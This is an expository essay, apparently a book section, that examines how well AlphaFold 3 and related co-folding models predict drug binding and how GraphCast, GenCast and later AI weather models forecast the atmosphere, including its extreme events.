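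AlphaFold 3 beat programs specialized for a single type of complex in almost every category. For RNA on its own, the best entry aided by human experts in the 2022 CASP round was still more accurate. AlphaFold 3 also predicts fixed shapes rather than movement. Cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for disposal, is open when unbound and closed when certain drugs bind to it, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases.

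### Accuracy against docking software

Chemists have long used docking software to predict where a ligand will sit. It takes a known protein structure, tries the ligand in many positions and orientations, and scores each one with an approximate formula for the forces involved. The usual measure of error is the root-mean-square deviation:

RMSD = √[ (d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N ]

where N is the number of ligand atoms and each d is the distance between an atom's predicted and measured positions. A prediction counts as correct if the RMSD is below 2 ångströms. If three of four atoms are off by 1 ångström and the fourth by 3, the RMSD is √(12/4), or about 1.7, so the prediction passes.

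The main comparison used PoseBusters, a benchmark of protein–ligand structures released in 2021 or later. Abramson and colleagues trained a separate version of AlphaFold 3 on structures released by September 2019, to keep the benchmark structures out of its training data. The AlphaFold 3 scores below come from *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. The scores for the docking program AutoDock Vina and for DiffDock, an earlier neural network, come from *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025).

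| Program | Told where the binding site is? | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| DiffDock | No | 38% |
| AlphaFold 3 | No | 80.5% |
| AutoDock Vina | Yes | about 60% |
| AlphaFold 3 | Yes | 93.2% |

AlphaFold 3 did better than Vina even though only Vina was given the binding site. Vina also had the advantage of starting from the protein's measured shape in the complex it had to predict, which nobody would have in real use.

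### Altered binding sites

As with AlphaFold 2, this accuracy could come from learned physics or from recognizing familiar patterns. To distinguish the two, Masters and colleagues altered proteins so that the ligand should no longer bind, then checked whether co-folding models still put it in the same place.

Their main example was CDK2, a protein involved in cell division, which binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. They replaced all 11 of the amino acids that touch ATP, in three different ways. Replacing them with glycine, the smallest amino acid, removed most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. Replacing them with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, filled the pocket. In the third version, they replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

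The researchers tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. With the glycine substitutions, all four still placed ATP essentially in its usual position. With phenylalanine, two placed it entirely inside the filled pocket, the other two placed it nearby, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. With the dissimilar amino acids, the models again placed ATP in the original site. Three of the four gave similar results for a second protein, MEK1, whose structure with the ligand tested was not in their training data.

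Removing a contact does not always stop a molecule from binding, so the team checked its expectations with physics simulations. In the simulations, ATP was bound to normal CDK2 61% of the time and to the glycine version 42% of the time, so it was reasonable to predict that ATP would stay in place in the glycine version. ATP was never bound to the other two versions, so those predictions were clearly wrong.

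The researchers then made the same kinds of changes to 285 protein–ligand complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. More than half of the ligands it had originally placed correctly stayed where they were. Among its high-confidence predictions, 78% were within 2 ångströms of the measured position before the changes and 42% to 52% afterward. AlphaFold 3 therefore responded to the changes, but far too weakly.

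Altering the ligand had more effect. The team added methyl groups one by one to a glucose molecule to block the hydrogen bonds that hold it in its protein. In the simulations, the glucose was bound 91% of the time with no methyl groups, 81% with one and 6% with two. AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of the pocket but kept it nearby. When the researchers replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with positively charged groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved part of the molecule away, while the other two models hardly moved it.

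Masters and colleagues suggest that the alignment explains much of this. Changing 11 of a protein's amino acids barely alters which related sequences a search finds, so most of the network's input still describes a protein that binds ATP. AlphaFold 2 had the same weakness with cut and mutated proteins.

A fair objection to the test is that co-folding models learn from complexes in which the ligand is bound and have to put it somewhere, so they can't output "it doesn't bind". They could still give their predictions low confidence, but Masters and colleagues found that they often gave physically impossible structures considerable confidence. This could badly mislead a chemist who wants to know whether a new mutation will make a tumor resistant to a drug.

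### Molecules unlike the training data

Drug designers mostly work with new molecules, so it matters how fast a model's accuracy falls as complexes become less similar to its training data. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a benchmark called Runs N' Poses, which contains 2,600 protein–ligand systems released after September 2021, the training cutoff of the four models tested.

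The researchers compared each system with everything in the training data. Their similarity score was the share of the binding pocket that matched, multiplied by how closely the two ligands overlapped in shape and chemical features. If 80% of the pocket matched and the ligands overlapped by 50%, the similarity was 40 out of 100. To count as correct, a prediction needed a ligand RMSD below 2 ångströms and accurate distances between ligand and protein.

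All four models became steadily less accurate as similarity fell, including AlphaFold 3, which was slightly ahead. The models usually found the right pocket and got its general shape right, but placed unfamiliar ligands in it incorrectly. They did better with ligands that appear in many different proteins in the archive, such as relatives of amino acids and nucleotides.

To check whether the unfamiliar systems were simply harder, the researchers gave docking software the measured shape of each protein and the location of its pocket. The software's accuracy was about the same at every level of similarity, so the physics of the unfamiliar systems was no more difficult. The researchers also tried a crude method that copied the ligand's position from the most similar known complex. Judged by RMSD alone, this was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the familiar systems.

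These results change the meaning of the PoseBusters scores. By Škrinjar's measure, 87% of the complexes in that benchmark have a similarity above 50 to the training data, so AlphaFold 3 had usually been trained on something close to the answer, though not on the answer itself. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* reached a similar conclusion with a separate set of tests, finding that co-folding models generally beat docking software but have trouble with new binding positions.

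Developers have fixed some of the faults. A version of Boltz-1 that uses simple physical rules to steer the atoms at each diffusion step avoids most overlaps and distorted molecules. But neither this version nor its successor Boltz-2, which was trained on over 25,000 more structures, was any better at placing unfamiliar ligands.

Isomorphic Labs (2026) acknowledged that AlphaFold 3 could struggle with unfamiliar complexes and presented a successor, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE). On the Runs N' Poses systems least similar to the training data (similarity of 20 or below), IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3. Given only cereblon's sequence, it also located a newly discovered binding pocket that stays hidden until a ligand opens it.

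IsoDDE is secret, so nobody outside the company knows how it achieves this. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi said IsoDDE's accuracy on unfamiliar molecules suggests that the company did "something pretty novel". Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda noted that Isomorphic had been seeking access to companies' private structures, and that nobody knows how much such data helped. Gabriele Corso, one of Boltz-2's developers, doubts that it was essential, because his team was making gains with public data. Whatever the explanation, poor generalization was a limit of one generation of models, not of narrow systems in general. Nothing published about IsoDDE suggests that overcoming it required knowledge of anything beyond molecules.

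### How tightly a molecule binds

A drug also has to bind tightly enough to work at a safe dose. Binding strength, called affinity, is hard to calculate because small errors in energy produce large errors in affinity. At room temperature, a difference of about 1.4 kilocalories per mole makes binding ten times stronger or weaker. The most accurate established method, free-energy perturbation, simulates the motion of all the atoms while gradually turning one ligand into another, but it is too slow for screening large collections of molecules.

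In *Boltz-2*, Passaro, Corso and colleagues (2025) added an affinity predictor to a co-folding model and trained it on millions of laboratory measurements. On a standard benchmark of four proteins, its predictions correlated with experiment at 0.66, which accounts for about 44% of the variation in affinity (0.66² ≈ 0.44). Its accuracy on this benchmark approached that of free-energy perturbation, with less than a thousandth of the computation. The team also tested Boltz-2 on eight sets of unpublished measurements from the drug company Recursion. The correlation was above 0.55 on three sets, and performance was limited on the other five.

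Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery*, compared Boltz-2 with their own physics-based method on 38,482 compounds for two proteins. The two methods agreed weakly to moderately overall, but there was no significant correlation among the 100 compounds that Boltz-2 ranked highest for each protein. This is weaker evidence against Boltz-2 than it may seem, because the comparison was with another calculation rather than with experiments, and compounds chosen for their high scores differ little in score, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Wan and colleagues also cite an earlier evaluation in which Boltz-2 was very good at separating binders from non-binders but less precise at ranking the binders. Boltz-2 is therefore more useful for cutting a library of half a million compounds down to a few hundred than for choosing the best of ten.

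Boltz-2's affinity predictor also ignores water, ions and other molecules that help the ligand bind, and Passaro's team warns that this matters where binding depends on them. These surroundings do affect binding, as one would expect from the whole-world argument, but they all lie within a few ångströms of the ligand. Isomorphic Labs reports that IsoDDE can now beat free-energy perturbation, a physics method, on public benchmarks without the measured protein structure that method requires.

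Benchmarks can also understate a model's usefulness. In tests on known ligands, AlphaFold 2's structures had seemed worse for docking than experimental ones. But when teams used both to search for new ligands, they found about as many with each, and of about the same quality, according to *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*.

### From a target to an approved drug

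Finding a molecule that binds is an early step in developing a drug. The whole process can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to figures cited in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). The table shows the usual steps and where structure prediction can help.

| Step | What people do | Use of structure prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Target choice | Pick a protein whose activity seems to drive the disease | Shows whether it has a pocket, but not whether blocking it will help patients |
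| Finding hits | Search for molecules that bind to it | Direct |
| Optimization | Make the molecule bind tightly and selectively, dissolve, and last in the body | Direct for binding, slight for the rest |
| Preclinical tests | Check safety and dosage in cells and animals | Slight; may warn of binding to the wrong proteins |
| Phase 1 | Test safety and dose in 20 to 100 people | None |
| Phase 2 | Look for benefits and side effects in up to several hundred patients | None |
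| Phase 3 | Compare it with a placebo or another treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients | None |
| Review | Regulators weigh the evidence | None |
| Market | Manufacture it, set a price, persuade insurers and doctors | None |

From Phase 1 on, progress depends on finding patients, waiting for results, and satisfying regulators and buyers. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* cites US Food and Drug Administration estimates that about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, 33% pass Phase 2, and 25% to 30% pass Phase 3. If the Phase 3 rate is 28%, the chance of passing all three is 0.70 × 0.33 × 0.28, or about 6.5%. The trade group BIO counted trials from 2011 to 2020 and found a much higher pass rate in Phase 3, 58%, but a lower one in Phase 1. Its overall success rate, including regulatory review, was about 8%.

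In *Why 90% of clinical drug development fails and how to improve it?* (2022), Duxin Sun and colleagues attribute 40% to 50% of clinical failures to the drug not working well enough and about 30% to toxicity. Another 10% to 15% come from poor drug-like properties, such as the body absorbing too little of the drug, and about 10% from weak commercial demand or poor planning. Many drugs that don't work still bind to their target as intended, but the disease depends on that target less than people had thought. Predicting the protein's shape would not have revealed this.

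### What a faster step saves

If a step takes up a fraction f of a program's time and becomes s times faster, the time saved is

f × (1 − 1/s)

This can't exceed f, however large s gets. Suppose that working out protein structures takes 5% of a 15-year program. Software that made that step instant would save nine months and leave more than 14 years.

A prediction that makes later steps more likely to succeed can save much more, because the successful drugs have to pay for the failures. Imagine that each candidate costs $30 million before trials, $10 million in Phase 1, $30 million in Phase 2 and $150 million in Phase 3. (These are round numbers for illustration.) Only the candidates that pass one phase incur the cost of the next, so with the FDA's rates the average spending per candidate is

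30 + 10 + (0.70 × 30) + (0.70 × 0.33 × 150) ≈ $96 million

About 6.5% succeed, so each success costs about $1.48 billion. Here is how three improvements would change that:

| Improvement | Cost per success | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.48 billion | – |
| A step that takes 5% of all spending becomes free | $1.40 billion | 5% |
| Phase 2 pass rate rises from 33% to 50% | $1.16 billion | 22% |
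| Phase 3 pass rate rises from 28% to 42% | $0.99 billion | 33% |

Raising the Phase 2 success rate saves less because more candidates then enter the expensive Phase 3. It still saves over four times as much as making the 5% step free.

Structure prediction could raise these rates somewhat. If a model could reliably predict which of the body's thousands of other proteins a molecule will bind to, chemists could drop some toxic candidates before trials. This would require accurate binding affinities for unfamiliar pairs of molecules, where the public models have been weakest. Structure prediction could also let chemists use targets they had given up on for lack of a known pocket. Those targets may still not matter in the disease, and that problem causes the largest group of failures.

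### AI-designed drugs in trials

The clinical record so far is consistent with this. Bilodeau reports that the few AI-developed drugs to have reached trials tend to do better than others in Phase 1, but the advantage might not last in later testing. Phase 1 mostly tests whether the molecule is safe, which depends heavily on its chemistry, while Phase 2 also tests whether the target was a good choice. In one well-known setback, a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified using AI never got past an early-stage trial.

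As of October 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill under FDA review, with a decision due in early 2027. In its two main trials, about 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. But it is a doubtful example of AI design, because Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it by combining physics simulations with machine learning to assess over 13,000 compounds against a known target. Nimbus identified the drug in 2020, four years before AlphaFold 3 came out.

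Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, has a better claim. The drug is meant to treat a disease that scars the lungs, and its developers credit generative AI with both the molecule and the choice of its target, a protein called TNIK. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 milliliters on the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. A Phase 3 trial began in September 2026, in which about 320 patients will receive a year of treatment. Its main results are due in October 2029.

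IsoDDE has no clinical record yet. In November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding, reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immune disease, and said its first drugs were on their way to trials.

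## GraphCast and GenCast: forecasting the global atmosphere

Anyone can check a weather forecast within days, whereas it can take years to learn whether a drug works. Weather is also a harder test for a narrow system than protein folding in one respect, because the atmosphere, unlike proteins, wasn't shaped by natural selection to behave reliably. It exchanges heat and moisture with oceans, soil, forests and cities, and tiny disturbances can grow and change the weather over a continent. Even so, AI systems trained only on past weather now produce more accurate global forecasts than the best physics-based models on most standard measures.

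### Forecasting with physics

Conventional forecasting, called numerical weather prediction, begins with an estimate of the present state of the whole atmosphere. Satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations leave gaps between them, and their readings contain errors. A weather center therefore takes its own earlier forecast for the current hour and corrects it with the new observations. This process is called data assimilation, and the resulting starting state is called an analysis. For a single temperature, the correction is

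analysis = forecast + K × (observation − forecast), with K = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_o²)

where σ_f and σ_o are the typical errors of the forecast and the observation. Suppose the earlier forecast was 14 degrees, with a typical error of 2, and a thermometer reads 16, with a typical error of 1. Then K is 4/5 and the analysis is 14 + 0.8 × 2 = 15.6 degrees. A real system does this for millions of values together, using physics to work out what a pressure reading implies about the wind nearby.

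A supercomputer then solves equations on a grid to predict how air, heat and moisture will move. Clouds and gusts smaller than a grid cell don't appear in the solution, so meteorologists add approximate formulas for their average effect. The best-known system of this kind belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organization. Its most detailed forecast, HRES, used a grid with points a tenth of a degree apart and took about an hour to run. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) point out in *GraphCast* that such forecasts improve with faster computers, but not with larger archives of past weather. Experts have to improve the equations and approximations by hand.

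### How GraphCast works

GraphCast replaces the equations used to forecast the weather, but it still relies on a weather center for the starting state. Its input is two analyses, one for the present and one for six hours earlier. Each has a grid point every quarter of a degree, or about every 28 kilometers at the equator, for a total of 721 × 1,440 = 1,038,240 points. The five surface variables at each point are temperature, pressure, rainfall and two components of the wind. The six variables at each of 37 pressure levels are temperature, humidity, three components of the wind and a measure of the level's height. Each point therefore has 5 + 6 × 37 = 227 numbers, and each analysis has about 236 million. The variables do not include soil moisture, sea temperature or smoke.

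The calculation runs on a graph, meaning a set of nodes joined by links. To place the nodes, the engineers started with an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. They divided every triangle into four and repeated this six times, until 40,962 nodes covered the globe evenly. They kept the links from every round of division, so some links join close neighbors and others span thousands of kilometers. The network first gathers the data from the grid points around each node. Over the next 16 layers, every node receives numbers from the nodes it is linked to and updates its own, so information can cross the planet in a few steps. A last layer converts the result back to the grid as a change to add to the present weather:

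X(t + 6 h) = X(t) + f( X(t), X(t − 6 h) )

where X is the state of the atmosphere and f is the network. The program then feeds the predicted state back in as input and repeats. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes less than a minute on a single AI chip.

GraphCast has 36.7 million weights, fewer than half as many as AlphaFold 2. Lam's team trained it on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis. To make ERA5, ECMWF ran decades of old observations through the physics model and data assimilation system it was using in 2016, which gave a consistent record without gaps. The training data covered 1979 to 2017, or about 57,000 states at six-hour intervals. The team trained the network to minimize mean squared error, at first over a single step and later over as many as 12 steps in a row, so that its inputs included its own earlier errors. Training took about four weeks on 32 chips.

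The results appeared in *Science* in 2023. The team compared GraphCast with HRES on weather from 2018, using 69 combinations of variable and level at 20 lead times, for a total of 1,380 targets. GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3% of them. Most of the targets where it did worse were in the stratosphere, which had the least weight in training. Without the two highest levels tested, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining 1,180 targets. On the standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns, its error was about 7% to 14% lower than that of HRES. The team left out rainfall because the rainfall in ERA5 has known biases. They also scored each system against its own kind of analysis (ERA5 for GraphCast, and for HRES the analyses from which its forecasts start), a choice that later became important in the argument over extreme weather.

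GraphCast has no input for greenhouse gases, although the climate is warming. Lam and colleagues trained versions on data ending in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020 and tested them all on 2021. The oldest version was still competitive with HRES, but the newer ones were better, perhaps because they had learned from more recent conditions. Factors missing from the inputs do affect the task, but engineers can deal with a slow change like warming by retraining the network on newer data, without giving it any information about the cause.

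### Half a storm in two places

A network trained on squared error averages the plausible outcomes, whether they are positions of a ligand or of a storm. Suppose that a storm will lower the air pressure by 20 units at its center a week from now, and that it is equally likely to be over town A or town B. Let a and b be the pressure drops in the forecast for the two towns. The expected squared error is

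½ [ (a − 20)² + b² ] + ½ [ a² + (b − 20)² ]

which is smallest when a = b = 10. Here is how that compares with the alternatives:

| Forecast | Error if the storm is at A | Error if the storm is at B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full storm at A | 0 | 800 | 400 |
| No storm | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Half-strength storm at both | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Training therefore pushes the network to forecast two weak storms, although there will certainly be one strong storm. This looks like blurring on a map, and the blurring gets worse at longer lead times because more outcomes become possible.

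Blurring can also distort quantities calculated from the forecast, such as wind speed. If the wind will blow at 15 meters per second from either the west or the east, the average of the two is no wind. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) found that GraphCast's wind speeds were much too low for this reason.

HRES follows one possible course of the weather, so its forecasts aren't blurred. Squared error penalizes it for this, so Lam's team also compared the two systems after blurring each by whatever amount most improved its score. GraphCast still scored better on 88.0% of the targets. Blurring accounts for only a little of its lead, but a blurred map is of limited use to someone preparing for a storm.

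### GenCast's ensembles

Weather centers express uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different states or differ in other small ways. ECMWF's ensemble, ENS, has 50 of these forecasts, called members. GenCast, Google DeepMind's successor to GraphCast, produces its ensemble with a diffusion model, the type of model AlphaFold 3 uses for molecules. It starts from random noise and the two most recent states of the atmosphere and produces a possible state 12 hours ahead. Thirty such steps make a 15-day forecast, which takes about eight minutes on one chip. Running the model again with new noise produces another member. In the storm example, about half the members would show a full-strength storm at A and the rest would show one at B, so a user could estimate a 50% chance for each town.

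The usual score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For members x and an observed value y it is

CRPS = average of |xⱼ − y| − ½ × average of |xⱼ − xₖ|

and lower is better. Suppose the storm hits A. Half the members have a pressure drop of 20 there and half have 0, so their average distance from the truth is 10. Two members chosen at random also differ by 10 on average, so the CRPS is 10 − 5 = 5. For a single forecast the second term is zero, and the half-strength storm scores |10 − 20| = 10. The ensemble gets credit for including the real outcome, but members spread more widely than necessary would raise the first term by more than they saved in the second.

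In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) trained GenCast on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018 and compared its forecasts for 2019 with those of ENS. GenCast had a significantly better CRPS on 97.2% of 1,320 targets, and on 99.6% of the targets more than 36 hours ahead. Its largest gains were between 10% and 30%. The spread of its ensemble members matched the size of its errors about as well as ENS's did.

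To see how much the diffusion method mattered, the team trained a network of the same design to produce a single forecast, then ran it many times from randomly altered starting states. This version matched or beat ENS on 82% of the targets, but its forecasts were blurry and too similar to one another. GenCast beat this version on 99% of the targets. Learning the range of possible outcomes evidently works much better than learning the average and adding variety afterward.

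A probability is useful because people can weigh it against costs. In a simple model of such decisions, preparing for an event costs C, being caught unprepared costs L, and preparing is worthwhile whenever the event's probability exceeds C/L. If staging relief supplies for a heat wave costs a twentieth of the harm they would prevent, a city should do so at any probability above 5%. Price's team calculated that GenCast's forecasts would be worth 1.9 times as much as those of ENS in a case like this, when the next day could bring the hottest weather in seven years. GenCast provides only the probability. Someone else has to estimate the two costs, which depend on hospitals, housing, budgets and how many people live alone.

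Google DeepMind has since replaced GenCast with a faster-improving line of models. One of them, *WeatherNext 2*, is trained directly on the CRPS. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes it under the name FGN. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that WeatherNext 2's CRPS for temperatures over land three days ahead was 25% better than that of ENS, and GenCast's was 17% better.

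### In operation, and still dependent on physics

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading weather centers are now bringing AI models into regular service. ECMWF has run its own AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based system since February 2025, and added an ensemble version that July. In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration introduced a global AI model adapted from GraphCast in December 2025. Weather services seldom use the raw output of these models as the final forecast. They correct it statistically, blend it with output from other models and have meteorologists review it.

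These systems rely on physics-based models for both training and forecasting. They learned from ERA5 data, which ECMWF produced with such a model, and every new forecast starts from an analysis that a weather center made with one. For this reason, Lam and colleagues wrote that GraphCast should not be regarded as a replacement for traditional forecasting.

Some newer systems forecast directly from observations. The best known is Aardvark Weather, presented in 2025. It produces a global forecast from satellite, balloon, ship and weather station readings, without a physics-based analysis. On a coarse grid, it beat the main US physics-based model on several measures. However, its training used ERA5, so it still depended on physics-based modeling of past weather. It showed that a network can learn data assimilation, but did not show that one could have learned global forecasting from raw observations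 alone.

This dependence qualifies the claim that AI has mastered forecasting by itself, but it doesn't support the whole-world argument. The physics-based model contributes a better description of the atmosphere, and it contains no more information about banks or hospitals than GraphCast does.

### Whether the networks learned how air behaves

As with AlphaFold, the accuracy could come from learned physics or from familiar patterns. Hakim and Masanam investigated this in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023), using Pangu-Weather, a Huawei network also trained on ERA5.

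Hakim and Masanam gave the network situations unlike any real day. Each experiment began with the average atmosphere for a season, which is smoother than real weather. They held this average steady by subtracting the change that the network predicted for it, then added a local disturbance and followed what happened. In real air, a disturbance spreads only as fast as winds and waves can carry it. In all four experiments, the disturbance spread outward realistically. Hakim and Masanam had expected it to affect the whole globe immediately, because nobody had built that speed limit into the network.

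In one experiment, the researchers created a patch of low pressure partway up the atmosphere over the North Pacific and left the winds unchanged. Air should begin flowing toward the low, then turn right because of the earth's rotation until it circles the low. After one hour in the network's forecast, the added wind was blowing inward at about 5 meters per second. After three hours it had reached about 10 and begun to turn, and after six it was nearly parallel to the lines of equal pressure. When the researchers moved the low to the equator, where this turning effect vanishes, the air flowed straight toward its center and turned more slowly.

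Another experiment placed weak storms in the tropical Atlantic. Those with a pressure drop of less than about 5 hectopascals did not intensify, while stronger ones became hurricanes. Real hurricanes draw their energy from the heat that water vapor releases as it condenses. Pangu-Weather has no variable for that heat, but when Hakim and Masanam removed all the moisture from the air, a storm that had previously intensified died away instead. In the remaining experiments, steady heating in the tropics sent waves toward higher latitudes, and a disturbance in the winter jet stream produced realistic storms and fronts. The same disturbance had much less effect in summer, as expected.

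These are good reasons to think that the network contains a world model of the atmosphere, but they are less informative about how precise that model is. Hakim and Masanam compared the results with theory and earlier studies, mostly qualitatively, and did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model.

Small errors are a harder test. In the real atmosphere, the smallest errors should grow fastest, because they begin in small eddies and clouds that change quickly, and then spread to larger scales. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. If errors doubled every day regardless of size, halving the starting error would always add a day of useful forecasts. But smaller errors grow faster, so each halving adds less than the one before. If the gains were 1 day, then ½, then ¼ and so on, they would never total more than 2 days, however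 good the observations became.

Physics-based models reproduce this behavior, but in 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that Pangu-Weather does not. Later work found the same in other AI models, including GenCast. In these AI models, differences caused by tiny changes to the starting state grow at much the same rate whatever their initial size.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to missing detail in the training data. They used a standard set of equations with eight slow variables, representing large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones, representing small-scale processes. Like AI weather models, networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast well but had no butterfly effect. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on all the variables at short intervals, tiny errors grew rapidly, as they should, but forecasts of the slow variables were about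 seven times worse.

The team found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather. The version with 24-hour steps produced useful forecasts for 9.3 days and had no butterfly effect, while the version with one-hour steps had something like a butterfly effect but produced useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. This comparison alone is ambiguous, because the one-hour version has to run 24 times as often and has more chances to accumulate errors. The simpler equations help to separate the two explanations, because networks that had only the slow variables mostly kept their accuracy and still lacked the butterfly effect, even with the shortest steps.

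The researchers' explanation is that the networks learn the average effect of small-scale processes without representing the processes themselves, and so avoid their fast-growing errors. This is difficult to reconcile with the third premise of the whole-world argument. The small scales do affect the large ones, as the first premise implies, yet these networks forecast the large scales better when their data left the small ones out. GraphCast learned from 39 years of records, far fewer than the roughly 10³⁰ years that an old estimate held necessary for forecasting from past weather alone. That estimate wrongly assumed that a forecaster would have to find a past state closely matching the present one.

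A simplified atmosphere may not suit every purpose, however. Hassanzadeh's team also trained networks to run the weather backward. One could reconstruct large-scale patterns from up to 6.5 days earlier, while its forward counterpart could predict them up to 9.1 days ahead. Running physical equations backward fails quickly because processes such as friction destroy information about the past. The networks have therefore learned an atmosphere that is more reversible than the real one. This doesn't harm forecasts for the coming week, but the team warns that it could matter in climate simulations spanning decades.

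### Record-breaking weather

People need forecasts most when the weather is unlike anything they have prepared for. The equations in a physics-based model apply to a record heat wave just as they do to ordinary weather, but a neural network may have no similar example to learn from.

In 2025 Qiang Sun and colleagues tested this by training versions of FourCastNet, another AI weather model, on data without any tropical cyclones of category 3 or above. These versions could not forecast category 5 storms. Versions trained on data that lacked strong storms in only the Atlantic or only the Pacific could forecast category 5 storms in both oceans. The model could apply what it had learned about strong storms in one ocean to the other, but it could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

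A global assessment the next year seemed to show the same weakness in ordinary use. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found the highest and lowest temperatures and strongest winds in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month at every land point outside Antarctica. They then collected the cases from 2020 that broke these records, including 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third AI model, FuXi, all had larger errors than HRES on these cases at nearly every lead time, although most of the AI models were more accurate on ordinary days. The AI models predicted too few records, and made the hot ones too cool and the cold ones too warm. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if the forecasts were capped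 near the most extreme values in the training data.

### Why one forecast and many give different answers

Two papers from October 2026 dispute this interpretation. The AI models in Zhang's study were deterministic, meaning they give one forecast instead of a range. Because they are trained to minimize squared error, that forecast is close to the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme.

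The effect can reverse a ranking even when two forecasts contain the same information. Suppose that a town's temperature typically departs from its seasonal average by 4 degrees, and that a program forecasts the true departure plus a random error of typically 2 degrees. Its mean squared error is lowest if we multiply every forecast by

4² / (4² + 2²) = 0.8

which pulls uncertain forecasts toward the average. Here are the typical errors before and after:

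| True departure from average | Original forecast | Forecast × 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All days together | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| A 12-degree record | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| A 16-degree record | 2.0 | 3.6 |

The adjusted forecast is more accurate overall but less accurate on records, and its error grows with the size of the record. The adjustment sets no upper limit on the forecast, and dividing by 0.8 would recover the original. A network trained on squared error produces forecasts like the adjusted one. HRES forecasts are more like the original, because HRES simulates a single course of the weather and nothing pulls it toward the average.

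Selecting days by what actually happened can favor forecasts that exaggerate, so Zhang and colleagues also selected days for which the forecasts themselves predicted a record. HRES still did better. But their main comparison used different ground truths for the AI models and HRES. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid with a common ground truth. For record heat and cold, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES when ERA5 was the ground truth, and larger errors when ECMWF's operational analyses were. For observed wind records, HRES was more accurate with either ground truth. The evidence of a real weakness in deterministic AI models is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

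An ensemble avoids the problem of averaging because some of its members can go well above the record even when their average stays below it. A good forecast needs the right share of members to do so. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ENS on the weather of 2022. They used a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of a forecast beyond the local record but includes every day, so that false alarms count as well as misses. Two days ahead, all four AI ensembles beat ENS, by 18% to 34% for heat and 34% to 41% for cold. Three were also 16% to 19% better for wind, while the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse.

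For heat far beyond the old records, the advantage grew to between 55% and 62%, but this is based on only 28 cases. ENS had predicted such heat about eight times as often as it happened, and most of the AI models' gain came from raising fewer false alarms. In the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were less accurate than those of ENS. At longer lead times, the AI models lost much of their advantage for extreme wind.

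Wessel and colleagues studied only heat, but on a finer grid and with operational forecasts from GenCast and WeatherNext 2. Between 39% and 45% of the records in 2022 were hotter than every member of ENS, depending on the lead time. The figure was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. A standard statistical correction lowered the ENS figure to between 9% and 16%, but the AI models still gave better probabilities. In forecasts of whether a record would be broken three days later, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the uncorrected ENS, GenCast 21% better and the corrected ENS 14% better.

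The choice of ground truth also affects these results. ERA5 contains 622,799 record-breaking cases for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analyses contain 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The two datasets differ most over mountains, where the coarser ERA5 smooths the terrain. Against ERA5, the operational AI models no longer had a consistent lead. Wessel's team therefore checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, and both AI models again beat ENS on records, by 7% to 19%. This is the most persuasive evidence in the dispute, because none of the models had trained directly on the station readings. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found a similar pattern for tropical cyclones, though in a much smaller sample: operational AI ensembles improved on ENS by more near the storms than over the whole globe.

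### Local records and true extrapolation

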